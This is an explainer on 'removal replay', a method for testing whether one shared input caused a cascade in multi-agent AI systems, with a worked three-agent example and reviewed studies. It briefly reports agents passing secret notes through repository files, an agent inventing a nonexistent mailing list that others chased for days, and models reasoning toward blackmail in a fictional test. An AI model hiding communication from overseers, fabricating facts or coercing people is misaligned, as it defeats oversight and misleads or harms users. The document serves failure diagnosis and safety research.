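# Replaying cascades across interacting AI agents when one shared input is removed

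## The question, the recorded run and a three-agent example

Removal replay tests whether a piece of content that several AI agents read, such as a post, a file or a tool result, contributed to what they did next. An investigator restarts the system from a saved point in the original run, removes the content, lets the agents run again and compares the outcome with runs that kept it. Software engineers use much the same logic when they undo one change to a program to see whether a bug disappears. The test is harder with interacting agents because they read one another's messages, so removing one post can change the behaviour of an agent that never saw it. Their messages are also partly random, so two runs from the same starting point can end differently even when nothing has been changed.

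### Agents and the channels between them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), commissioned by the Australian government, defines an AI agent as software that uses such a model to plan and carry out self-directed actions towards goals that people have set. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a command, and the software around it carries this out and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. Gradient Institute calls a group of agents a multi-agent system when they coordinate with one another or adapt to one another's behaviour, and warns that people cannot fully predict what the group will do from the design of any single agent.

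*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) calls current models stateless because they store nothing from one call to the next. One agent's output can therefore affect another agent only by reaching it as input, through some channel. Anthropic's manual for running its coding agents in groups, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, describes several channels. Each agent has a mailbox, a file where the software writes messages from the other agents, and agents with the right tools also see a common task list. Every agent also loads the same project file, CLAUDE.md, when it starts. That file is a shared input, meaning content that more than one agent reads, so a bad line in it reaches the whole team before any agent has sent a message.

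Larger groups of agents communicate in similar ways. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems and gave them a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library for successful submissions. Agents sometimes create their own channel. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that agents in an internal OpenAI test left one another notes as files in a repository.

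One agent's output becomes another's input, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts it, so a mistake that nobody checks can travel down the chain. A well-documented case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment run by the research group AI Digest. Its agents had memory files, a group chat, email and shared documents, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. While four of them were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 referred to a 93-person mailing list that did not exist and told another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* recounts that Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and that all four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list. In Gradient Institute's reading, the others took the file as evidence that the list had once existed. Users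 told the agents several times that it had not, but AI Digest explains that the claim kept coming back because the agents had recorded it in their memories.

Nobody can tell from the transcript whether the search would have started without the empty file. The message from o3 about the list was there in any case, and it might have been enough to start the search.

### What a log has to hold

The test starts from the recorded run, which is the original run together with its log of inputs, messages, actions and outcome. Some logs contain much more detail than others. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 220 failed runs from three agent systems. For each step, they kept its position in the run, the acting agent's name, the full text the agent received, the text it produced and, for any tool use, the tool's name, arguments, output and status. For each run,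 they also kept the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's code.

Many logs contain only outputs. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures in an older collection of such logs and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably work out what had gone wrong. When they removed the inputs and general run information from their own logs, one automated method's accuracy in identifying the decisive step fell from 0.30 to 0.17. Removal replay needs the inputs for a more basic reason, because without them the investigator does not know which agents read the shared input.

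To restart a system, the investigator needs more than text. They also need a saved point that records the files, memories and state of the running programs at that moment, and it is easy to leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls failed at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed procedure so that any difference between runs had to come from the environment. The restored copies had identical digital fingerprints, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot lacked the current position in the stream of random numbers that determined which calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that as well, all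 24 matched. The copies had agreed with one another throughout, so comparing them only with each other would have missed the fault.

### Asking what would have happened

A counterfactual question asks how events would have gone if one thing had been different. The easy way to answer it is to read the log and form a judgement, or to have a language model do so. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a reader of a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that occurred alongside it. High scores on existing tests are weak evidence that a method can make this distinction. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that the crude rule "always blame the last step" is right 67–96% of the time on existing collections of failures.

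The alternative is to run the other course of events. A definition in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) shows the pattern. In it, the run stays as it was up to some step, the ideal action replaces the one taken at that step, and the agents and their environment continue from there under the same policies. In practice, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, the paper's method estimates the result by reasoning over the log, without running anything. Removal replay follows the same pattern but changes what the agents read instead of what one agent did.

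### Messages as functions with a random draw

Structural causal models give such questions an exact form. A model of this kind is a list of variables, each with a rule for computing it from other variables and from a random term of its own. In the notation of Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, the rule for a variable V is

V := f(PA, U)

where PA, short for "parents", stands for the variables on which V directly depends, and U is the random term, or noise. An intervention overwrites one of the rules with a fixed value and leaves the rest alone. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a single agent's run in these terms: the text from which the agent decides, an action that the model draws at random, the result that the tool returns, and a score for the outcome at the end.

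The form suits language models because they already generate text in two stages. A neural network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and then separate code, the sampler, picks one token at random according to those probabilities. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a version in which each token is a deterministic function of the prompt, the model and the noise. A message is a string of such tokens, so it is also a function of what its author read plus a set of random draws. When another agent reads the message, the message becomes one of the parents of that agent's next message. Tools and surroundings fit the same scheme. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) treats the physical environment as a function with its own noise, which in a simulation may be just a random seed.

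When the noise is written out separately, "what would have happened" covers two different questions. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Chatzi et al., 2024) illustrates them with a model that, when a user asks for its favourite colour, answers blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. Suppose someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue. With new random draws, it thanks the user and asks for their favourite. With the draws from the original answer, it says that purple is the colour of lavender. New draws are a way to learn what the model tends to write after "purple", while reusing the old ones shows how this particular answer would have gone. The paper connects this difference to the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates the effects of interventions from counterfactuals. An investigator of a cascade may want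 to know how often the agents delete files when the note is absent, which needs only new draws for every message, or whether they would have deleted the files on that occasion, which depends on the draws that actually occurred.

### Three agents and a note

Suppose three agents manage a project's files. Agent 1 reads a note, N, which warns that storage is nearly full, and may then post the advice "clean up the old files". Agent 2 reads N and anything agent 1 has posted, and may post the same advice whether or not agent 1 did. Agent 3 never sees N. It reads only the other two agents' posts, and may delete files.

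The numbers below are pure invention and serve only as an illustration.

| Agent and action | What the agent has read | Probability of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 posts the advice | N | 0.80 |
| | no N | 0.10 |
| Agent 2 repeats the advice | N and agent 1's post | 0.90 |
| | N only | 0.50 |
| | agent 1's post only | 0.60 |
| | neither | 0.05 |
| Agent 3 deletes files | two posts | 0.80 |
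| | one post | 0.40 |
| | no posts | 0.02 |

In the recorded run N was present, agents 1 and 2 both posted, and agent 3 deleted the files.

As a structural causal model the example has three rules. Write A₁ and A₂ for the posts of agents 1 and 2, and D for the deletion:

A₁ = f₁(N, U₁)

A₂ = f₂(N, A₁, U₂)

D = f₃(A₁, A₂, U₃)

N does not appear in the third rule, so it can affect the deletion only through the posts. N affects agent 2 both directly and through agent 1. One possible f₁ takes a random number U₁ between 0 and 1 and has agent 1 post if U₁ is below 0.8 when N is present, or below 0.1 when N is absent. Other functions would give the same probabilities. The choice among them makes no difference if every run uses new draws, but it matters when the investigator wants to reuse the recorded run's draws in a run without N.

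To calculate how likely the deletion was with N present, we consider the four ways agents 1 and 2 can behave. The probability of each case is the probability of agent 1's action times the probability of agent 2's response to it. Multiplying this by agent 3's probability of deleting in that case gives the case's contribution to the total.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Chance of this case | Agent 3 deletes | Product |
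|---|---|---|---|---|
| posts | posts | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.576 |
| posts | silent | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.032 |
| silent | posts | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| silent | silent | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.650. The recorded run took the path in the first row, which accounts for about 89% of all deletions when N is present (0.576 out of 0.650).

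In a null replay, the investigator restarts the system just before agent 1 reads N, changes nothing and lets everything run with fresh draws. On average, 65 in 100 null replays end in deletion and 35 do not, even though N is present in all of them. An investigator who removed N, ran the agents once and found the files intact would therefore have learned little about N's effect. *ReplayRCA* makes the same point about attempts to repair a failed run: without a paired placebo run, the diagnosis gets credit for successes that the agent would have had on a second try anyway.

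### The order of the test

The test has four steps, which in the example look like this.

1. Remove the shared input. The investigator restores the saved point before agent 1 reads N and takes N out, or puts something harmless in its place. A run from this altered point is a removal replay.

2. Trace what depended on it. Agents 1 and 2 read N themselves. Agent 3 did not, but it read their posts, and that makes it a downstream agent as well: at least one of its inputs depended, directly or through others, on the removed content.

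3. Re-run the downstream agents, each on whatever the agents before it have now written. If agent 1 stays silent this time, agent 2 decides without agent 1's post.

4. Compare the share of removal replays that end in deletion with the share of null replays that do. The table supplies the second share, 0.650, by arithmetic. For a real system nobody has such a table, and the investigator has to estimate both shares by running the agents many times.

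## What takes the place of the removed input

The table in the example treats "no N" as a single condition. In a real system, the investigator has to decide what agents 1 and 2 read instead of the note. The investigator can delete the note, leave a notice in its place, swap in a harmless note, have the author write another one, or take the author out of the system. All of these run the agents "without N", but they can give different results.

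### Deleting, marking or replacing the text

Deletion comes closest to testing what the agents would have done if nobody had posted N. It also shortens the input and moves up everything after the note. If N was a separate message, the conversation loses a turn, and if the software wakes an agent whenever a message arrives, a different agent may act next. These changes are part of the answer if the investigator wants to know the post's full effect, because N is what woke the agent. They confound the result if the question is whether the warning about storage mattered, or whether any message would have triggered the cascade.

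A notice such as "message removed" keeps the turn but also informs the agents that somebody took a message down. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71.2% on a score that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. When Fu and colleagues marked each gap with a placeholder, performance rose by 35.7% on average. They suggest that models miss gaps because their attention mechanism weights text that is present, and a gap contains none. Those models are old now, though *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that check clinical notes for omissions. An agent will therefore often miss a clean deletion, but one that reads "message removed" may ask what the message said or become more careful. This makes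 the notice a good way to test what would have happened if a moderator had removed the post, but not if the post had never existed.

Blank space is probably a harmless replacement for a short note, but it may not be for a long document. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) padded multiple-choice exam questions for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy was 59.1% without padding. At a length of 4,096 tokens, it was 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with whitespace. Whitespace did not reduce accuracy at 2,048 tokens.

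Another way to blank out text is masking, which hides it from the model's attention but leaves the rest of the input at its old positions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 masked tokens, and attributes the drop to length itself. Liu disputes that for tasks where the model has to look up a fact. There, 32,000 tokens of visible filler did not reduce the small model's accuracy, but masking the same filler reduced it by 46 percentage points. Liu attributes this to the long jump in position numbers that masking leaves, which did not occur in the model's training. If so, an investigator who masked a long file could easily mistake the effect of masking for an effect of the file.

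The remaining way to change only the text is to replace it with something neutral. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a placebo with the same number of tokens and turns as the original. For N, this could be a note from the same sender about a change to the meeting room. The comparison then shows what effect the storage warning had beyond that of receiving a note of that length from that sender.

The placebo is easy to get wrong. "Storage is half empty" has the right length but makes a contrary claim. In Liu's lookup task, a single statement that contradicted the correct one raised the model's loss, a measure of error, by a factor of 9 to 110. An idealised history isn't neutral either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment with a repeated cooperation game in which researchers replaced most of an 80-round record with invented cooperative moves, and one model's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%.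 The placebo must also come from the same sender as the original. In another study they cite, researchers took wrong claims from a model's own earlier reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which the model explicitly corrected them rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nobody can be sure in advance that a given note has no effect, so it makes sense to try several and check whether the results agree.

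### Changing what the author does

If another agent wrote N, the investigator can return to the point just before it did and let it write again. Shah lists this among five operations on an agent's run, along with forcing an action, replacing what a tool returned, editing the history and swapping the model. Shah calls it the null intervention because the agent keeps the same model and inputs. The new note comes from the usual sender at the usual time and is something the agent might have written. The investigator learns how far the outcome depended on the particular version of N that the agent happened to write.

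*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces the step with a correction instead. A language model proposes several minimal edits, the system re-executes everything after the edited step, and the step counts as responsible if any edit makes the run succeed. Because the method searches for a repair, an edit can add new instructions. A corrected N might read "storage is nearly full, but do not delete anything", which could well save the files, but the agents would not have had that instruction if N had been missing.

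The most drastic option is to remove the agent that wrote the input. *CoEvolve* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this to learn from failed runs. It keeps the record up to a branch point, takes one agent off the list of those available, and runs the rest of the task again. This also removes everything else the agent would have done, including its other messages and any work that only it had the tools for. If the agent that wrote N also makes the backups, a run without that agent provides little evidence about N's effect.

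### How far results depend on the protocol

In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter when an agent is removed. They built teams of four or five worker agents on the model GPT-5.4 for four kinds of task: crafting items in a Minecraft-like game (PlanCraft), office work, research in a fixed collection of documents, and competitive programming. Each team had one of four structures: independent workers, peers, workers under a coordinating agent (the orchestrator), or workers under an orchestrator with direct links to each other as well.

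Lu and colleagues then compared four protocols: removing an agent and re-running the team, asking a language model to judge what would have happened without the agent, keeping the agent's role but switching its model to GPT-OSS-120B, and giving the agent an optimised prompt. They estimated the effects from 100 tasks of each kind and ran each set-up three times.

The difference between removing an agent and switching its model is clearest for the orchestrator. Removing it lowered the success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points, averaged over cases in which various other agents were missing too. Switching its model changed the success rate by between -4 and +3 points. The orchestrator therefore looks like the most important agent in the team under removal, but nearly interchangeable under model switching. Both results are right, because the teams needed a coordinator but performed about equally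 well with either model in that role. The programming teams had a similar bottleneck, since only one agent could edit the solution. In the teams without an orchestrator, removing that agent lowered success by 62 to 64 points, largely because no other agent had the editing tool.

The results also depended on which model was substituted. When three PlanCraft agents were replaced, success stayed near its starting level with Llama-3.1-8B but fell 5 to 6 points with Qwen3 models. Llama-3.2-3B did almost nothing useful, so replacing an agent with it was close to removing the agent. In a medical consultation system, replacing the models of three agents raised the medical ethics score by 4 points, while removing three agents lowered it by 4.6.

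Asking a model to predict the outcome without the input cost much less than re-running the agents, but it was much less reliable. On PlanCraft, the judges' predictions disagreed with the re-runs in 30–52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success where the team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better as a judge than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

These are average effects of whole agents over many tasks. A team can usually do without one note more easily than without its coordinator, so the gap between the results of deleting a note and replacing it may be far smaller than the gaps Lu and colleagues found. None of these experiments is a comparable test of a single shared input, so an investigator has to run both versions to measure the gap.

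### The case for resampling, and the reply

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, rejects removal altogether. Mahale argues that removing a step puts the system "off-distribution", or outside its normal conditions, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use. The argument comes from research on the insides of neural networks. Researchers there test a component by replacing its activity with an average value, which gives the rest of the network a combination of signals that the network would never produce by itself. Mahale therefore has the agent that produced the step, left unchanged, generate it again.

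Mahale's numerical evidence is weaker than it looks. It comes from a companion study by Mahale, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which compared pairs of defensible analyses and found that a claim about a network's inner workings flipped between the two analyses in 73.2% of pairs. The method of removal was only one of seven choices that varied between the analyses, so the figure does not measure how much of the instability came from that method.

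*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The researchers took the written reasoning of models that were about to commit blackmail in a fictional scenario and inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from other reasoning had almost no effect. When the researchers sampled many continuations from the model and picked ones with the desired meaning, the effects were larger, and for some meanings blackmail stopped completely. The models often ignored or overwrote text that did not fit their earlier reasoning, so an unnatural edit can hide a real influence.

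Still, an investigator who finds a planted or accidental post wants to know what would have happened without it, and resampling does not tell them. Suppose that N's author is an agent that writes a storage warning 90% of the time in that situation. With N present the deletion rate is 0.650. Without it, the same four-case calculation gives 0.048 + 0.016 + 0.018 + 0.017 = 0.099, so removing N lowers the rate by 0.551. If r is the probability that the author writes the warning again, and a note without the warning affects the agents no more than an absent note does, then after resampling the rate is

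r × 0.650 + (1 − r) × 0.099

With r = 0.9 this comes to 0.595, a drop of 0.055. The note's influence on the other agents is the same in both calculations, but resampling shrinks the measured effect by a factor of ten because nine of ten new notes repeat the warning. At r = 1 the measured effect is zero. Mahale recognizes this limit, and calls a zero from an author who always does the same thing "the absence of a measurement". Resampling a post planted by an attacker raises a further problem, because the investigator does not have the attacker's decision process and would have to invent one to draw from.

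Mahale asks which step of a system determined a decision, such as whether somebody gets credit, and resampling suits that question better than removal does. The objection to removal is also weaker for a post than for a step in a pipeline, because agents routinely read message boards that lack any given post. They rarely see a board where three replies discuss a missing post, so the investigator should restart the replay from a point before anyone has replied. If the author is an agent that sometimes leaves the warning out, the investigator can compromise by using Macar and colleagues' method, which is to draw many versions of the note and keep those that do not mention storage.

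### Quotations, memories and independent copies

By the time an investigator steps in, agent 1 may have quoted N, agent 2 may have saved "storage nearly full" to its memory, and a program may have put the warning into a daily summary. If these copies came from N, they would not have existed without it, and a replay that deletes only N still gives the agents the warning. Restarting from a complete state saved before any agent or program read N avoids this problem.

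To measure how much a leftover memory can matter, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted errors in 144 conversations with models that kept a long-term memory. An error could persist in that memory or in the user's next question, which might assume it was true. Correcting only the questions removed 27.5% of the remaining error, correcting only the memory removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. Errors sometimes stayed in memory after they had disappeared from the model's replies, so correct replies do not prove that the memory is free of errors.

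Searching for N's wording will not find all of its influence either. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked out reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted that reasoning, piece by piece, into a prompt without the hint. The more they pasted, the more often the model gave that wrong answer. A message that an agent wrote after reading N, or a file it changed, can likewise carry N's influence without quoting it, which is one reason not to copy either unchanged from the recorded run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that editing what an agent sees, while leaving the world as the original events shaped it, captures only part of the effect. Capturing the full effect requires restarting before the event, or changing both the history and the state of the world.

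An independent copy of the removed input has to stay in the replay. Suppose a monitoring program measured the disk and posted its own warning in another channel, in nearly the same words as N. It would have done so even if nobody had posted N. If the investigator deletes this warning too, the replay shows what the agents would have done had nobody told them about the storage problem, which tests the effect of the information rather than of the post. If the investigator keeps it, the outcome may hardly change, because either warning was enough on its own. That result is correct for N alone, though removing both warnings would give a different one. Whether to remove a copy depends on where it came from, and similar wording is a poor guide to that. If N and the monitor's warning both drew on the same faulty disk reading, the monitor's warning stays when the investigator removes N, but goes when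 they remove the reading.

The warning can also come back during the replay. Macar and colleagues found that models often regenerate a sentence after someone removes it from their reasoning, so they devised a measure of an idea's influence that uses only the runs in which the sentence's content never returns. In a removal replay, a warning that agent 1 works out from the disk figures belongs in the result, because it is part of what would have happened without N. Excluding those runs would also bias the comparison toward runs in which agent 1 happened not to look at the disk.

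## Why every downstream agent has to be run again

After removing N from the saved point, the investigator has to decide what the agents read from one another. A frozen message is one the investigator copies from the recorded run instead of having its author write it again. Freezing messages saves model calls and leaves less to chance, but it can bring N's influence back into the replay, because agent 1 wrote its post after reading N and agent 2 repeated that post.

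### A frozen message is a second intervention

The example's three rules show where reuse goes wrong. After the removal, each rule takes whatever values its inputs now have. With a prime for values in the run without N:

A₁′ = f₁(no N, U₁)

A₂′ = f₂(no N, A₁′, U₂)

D′ = f₃(A₁′, A₂′, U₃)

Whether the replay uses new draws or old ones, the second and third lines need A₁′, the post that agent 1 writes (or doesn't write) without N. If an investigator uses the recorded A₁ instead, they replace the rule f₁ with a constant, which is a separate intervention. The replay then tests what happens when someone removes N and also forces agent 1 to post the advice.

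Work on single agents follows the same logic. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) changes one step of an agent's reasoning and regenerates all the later steps. Other methods are often less strict. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *CausalFlow* predicts the steps after an edit when it cannot re-execute them, and TraceElephant, another tool for locating failures, changes the input to a step and then observes only three further steps. TraceElephant would therefore miss an effect that takes longer to reach the outcome.

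The mistake is easier to make with several agents. A single agent has one history, so it is easy to see what comes after the edit. In a group, each agent has its own history, so an investigator can correctly restart agent 2 with N deleted and still give it messages from the original run.

### The example at three depths

Suppose the investigator freezes both posts and runs only agent 3 again. Agent 3 reads the two posts and deletes the files with probability 0.80, as it does in the control, where N is present. N seems to have had no effect. The investigator could have predicted this without running anything, because everything agent 3 reads is the same in both cases.

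A more careful investigator also re-runs agents 1 and 2, but uses their saved prompts with N cut out. Without N, agent 1 posts with probability 0.10. Agent 2's saved prompt still contains agent 1's recorded post, so agent 2 posts with probability 0.60 whatever agent 1 does in the re-run. Agent 3 reads the new posts. The matching control also gives agent 2 its saved prompt but keeps N, so agent 1 posts with probability 0.80 and agent 2 with probability 0.90.

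If the investigator re-runs everything, agent 2 reads agent 1's output from the new run. The table gives each case's contribution to the probability of deletion, calculated as before.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 2 reads the old post, with N | Agent 2 reads the old post, no N | Everything re-run, no N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| posts | posts | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.576 | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.048 | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.048 |
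| posts | silent | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.032 | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.016 | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.016 |
| silent | posts | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.072 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.216 | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.018 |
| silent | silent | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.000 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.007 | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.017 |
| **Total** | | **0.680** | **0.287** | **0.099** |

Almost all of the gap between 0.287 and 0.099 comes from the row where agent 1 is silent and agent 2 posts. Agent 1 stays silent in 90% of the replays without N, but agent 2 reads a post from it every time. Agent 2 then gives the advice 60% of the time, compared with 5% if the board were empty.

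Set side by side, the three versions of the test give very different answers about the same note:

| What the investigator re-runs | Deletion with N | Deletion without N | Apparent effect of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 only | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| All three agents, but agent 2 reads the old post | 0.680 | 0.287 | 0.393 |
| All three agents, each on the new messages | 0.650 | 0.099 | 0.551 |

The control has to contain the same frozen messages as the removal replay. Subtracting 0.287 from the 0.650 of ordinary null replays would give 0.363, which mixes the effect of removing N with the effect of forcing an old post on agent 2. *ReplayRCA* applies this principle by putting the agent's original action through the same restore-and-continue procedure as the replacement action, with five fresh continuations of each.

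### Direct and total effects

The frozen replay is a wrong answer to the question of what N did to the outcome, but it correctly answers a narrower one. The total effect of N is the change in the outcome when every downstream agent responds to the removal. The direct effect is the change when later messages and actions stay as recorded. Let Y be the outcome, M the later messages and actions, and m their recorded values. Then

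total effect = E[Y | do(N present)] − E[Y | do(N absent)]

direct effect = E[Y | do(N present, M = m)] − E[Y | do(N absent, M = m)]

Here E is the average over the random draws, and "do" marks the values that the investigator sets. In the first formula the investigator does not set M, so the later messages follow their own rules. For the deletion, N's total effect is 0.551 and its direct effect is zero, as it should be, because agent 3 never read the note.

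Agent 2 is a more interesting case because it read both N and agent 1's post. Take agent 2's own post as the outcome. With agent 1's recorded post in front of it, agent 2 posts with probability 0.90 if N is there and 0.60 if it isn't, so the direct effect is 0.30. If agent 1 responds to the removal too, the probabilities are

with N: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.820

without N: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105

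and the total effect is 0.715. A developer who suspects that agent 2 trusts storage warnings too readily wants the 0.30. Somebody deciding whether to let such notes onto the board at all wants the total effect, because removing the note would change agent 1's behaviour as well.

Freezing is the right method for finding what an input did apart from other agents' reactions to it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a lawsuit over hiring discrimination. An applicant's sex may have influenced their qualifications, which may in turn have influenced the employer. But the court asks whether the employer would have decided differently about a person of the other sex with everything else the same, so the qualifications have to stay fixed.

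A direct effect also depends on the level at which the investigator holds the other variables. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug. The drug helps this patient only in combination with aspirin, so it has no direct effect if the patient is kept at the untreated level of no aspirin, but it does have one at a fixed dose of aspirin. Pearl calls the effect at the level the patient would naturally have had the natural direct effect, and the effect at a level someone else sets the controlled direct effect. Similarly, N raises agent 2's chance of posting by 0.30 if agent 1 has posted, but by 0.45 (from 0.05 to 0.50) if agent 1 has stayed silent.

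The natural version is hard to measure in human patients because it would require testing the same people with and without the treatment. It is easier to measure with a log, which already contains the post agent 1 wrote with N present. For a recorded run, the investigator only has to keep that post in place and remove N.

Some practical questions need agent 1 held at a level that is not in the log. Pearl mentions a firm that wonders whether to hide a decision from a competitor. The equivalent here is to hide N from agent 1 while agent 2 still reads it. Agent 1 then posts with probability 0.10, as it would without N. If it posts, the chance of deletion is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.76, and if it stays silent, 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21. Altogether this comes to

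0.1 × 0.76 + 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.265

Hiding the note from one agent would therefore reduce deletions from 65% to about 27%. A replay that reuses agent 1's recorded post could not have produced that figure. The investigator has to run agent 1 without the note first, then pass its new post to the downstream agents.

In the three-agent example, freezing hides part of the effect because both agents pass the advice on. If a later step works against an earlier one, freezing can even reverse the sign of the effect. Mahale shows this with a small artificial chain in which a retrieval step returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a tool call copies that value 90% of the time and otherwise returns the opposite. The score is 0.2 times the retrieval value minus 0.8 times the tool call value. In the recorded run both values were 1, for a score of −0.6. Redrawing the retrieval raises the score by 0.30 on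 average if the tool call is rerun, but lowers it by 0.10 on average if the tool call is frozen at 1. Mahale compares this to a retrieved document that supports approving a request but also leads a later verification step to raise a flag. This pattern may well be common in groups of agents, since they often include a reviewer.

### Could the frozen messages have occurred?

A frozen message can also be one that its author would rarely have written under the changed conditions. Mahale proposes measuring this by changing a step and then working out how likely the recorded later steps would have been.

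Mahale tried the check on a version of the chain in which both steps count equally towards the score, with the tool call again frozen at 1. In 0.899 of the cases where redrawing the retrieval returned the recorded value, the frozen tool call matched what the tool call would have done. The proportion fell to 0.097 where the redraw returned the opposite value. These figures are close to the 0.9 and 0.1 that the copying rate implies.

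The average of the two groups was 0.483, but it is uninformative because it stays near one half however closely the tool call follows the retrieval. When Mahale raised the copying rate to 0.99, the average was 0.482, while the separate figures moved to 0.990 and 0.010. Mahale therefore reports the two figures separately and looks mainly at the changed cases, since the unchanged ones involve no conflict between the frozen step and its new input. Where the figure for changed cases is low, Mahale treats the part of the effect that travels through later steps as known only within bounds.

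Freezing an agent's recorded message is least believable when the agent closely follows what it reads, because that message becomes less likely once the input is gone. Freezing also matters most in these cases, since more of the input's effect passes through the agent. The chance that agents 1 and 2 both post is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 with N and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 without it. Freezing both posts in the replay therefore places agent 3 in a situation that would arise in only 6 of 100 runs without N.

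The check has to be looser for real messages, because any exact wording is improbable even when nothing has changed. An investigator could have agent 1 write twenty new messages without N and count how many give the same advice as the recorded one. But this already requires running agent 1 again, so it would usually make more sense to pass the new messages on to the other agents.

### What later steps do when an input disappears

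How much rerunning matters depends on whether later steps change when the input is removed. If they mostly came out the same, freezing them would do little harm.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) ran the largest relevant experiment, reported in *Bridge Evidence*, on a single agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent used the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and answered 1,000 questions that require facts from more than one article. It could make up to four searches per question and saw at most ten paragraphs per search. For each paragraph the agent had read, they deleted only that paragraph, kept the log up to that point and reran the rest. They then compared the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns with the original run, and combined the three into one score.

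One of the questions asks for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who passed bills on global warming. The agent's first search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle as the governor but didn't mention her party. The agent put her name into its second query and found the answer. If an investigator deleted the passage but kept the original second query, the query would still contain her name, and the passage would look useless. To see what the passage contributed, the investigator has to make the agent write the second query again without it.

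Across 23,322 such deletions in runs with more than one turn, the agent did worse on the combined score in 36.85% of cases. The median change was zero on all three measures. The average change in answer quality was also close to zero and slightly favoured deletion, so improvement in some runs offset the harm in others. Some of these changes are probably noise. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues turned off random sampling but acknowledge that the model was still not perfectly repeatable. Null replays, in which nothing is deleted, are needed to find out how many of the 36.85% would have scored worse anyway.

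They also tried to predict these effects without re-running the agent. They gave each paragraph and the question to a model that had to answer immediately, and measured how much the paragraph helped. The rank correlation with the replay score was −0.026, or practically none. This model was a poor test, because it could answer hardly any of the questions with or without the paragraph. But the scores that search engines use to rank documents did no better, with a correlation of −0.016 in the cases where two such scores agreed. A paragraph's content alone was a very poor guide to what the agent would do without it.

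Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, found faster divergence in an agent that operates live websites, again working alone. At each step the agent picks an action, such as clicking a link, from a list. The researchers removed the action it had picked at the first step and let it continue. At the next step, the new run and the original chose the same action in only 28.1% of pairs. The pages they had reached also differed, with a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary. Agreement was 22.2% and 27.3% at the following two steps.

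This was a strong intervention because the agent could not repeat its first choice. Websites also change on their own, and Aghzal and colleagues do not report how often two runs agree when nothing is removed. The figures therefore overstate what a small deletion would do. The experiment does show a practical problem with freezing, since a recorded action may no longer be possible. A recorded click on "Add to basket" does nothing on a page without that button. Similarly, if agent 1 no longer writes a list of old files, an instruction to delete the files on the list refers to nothing.

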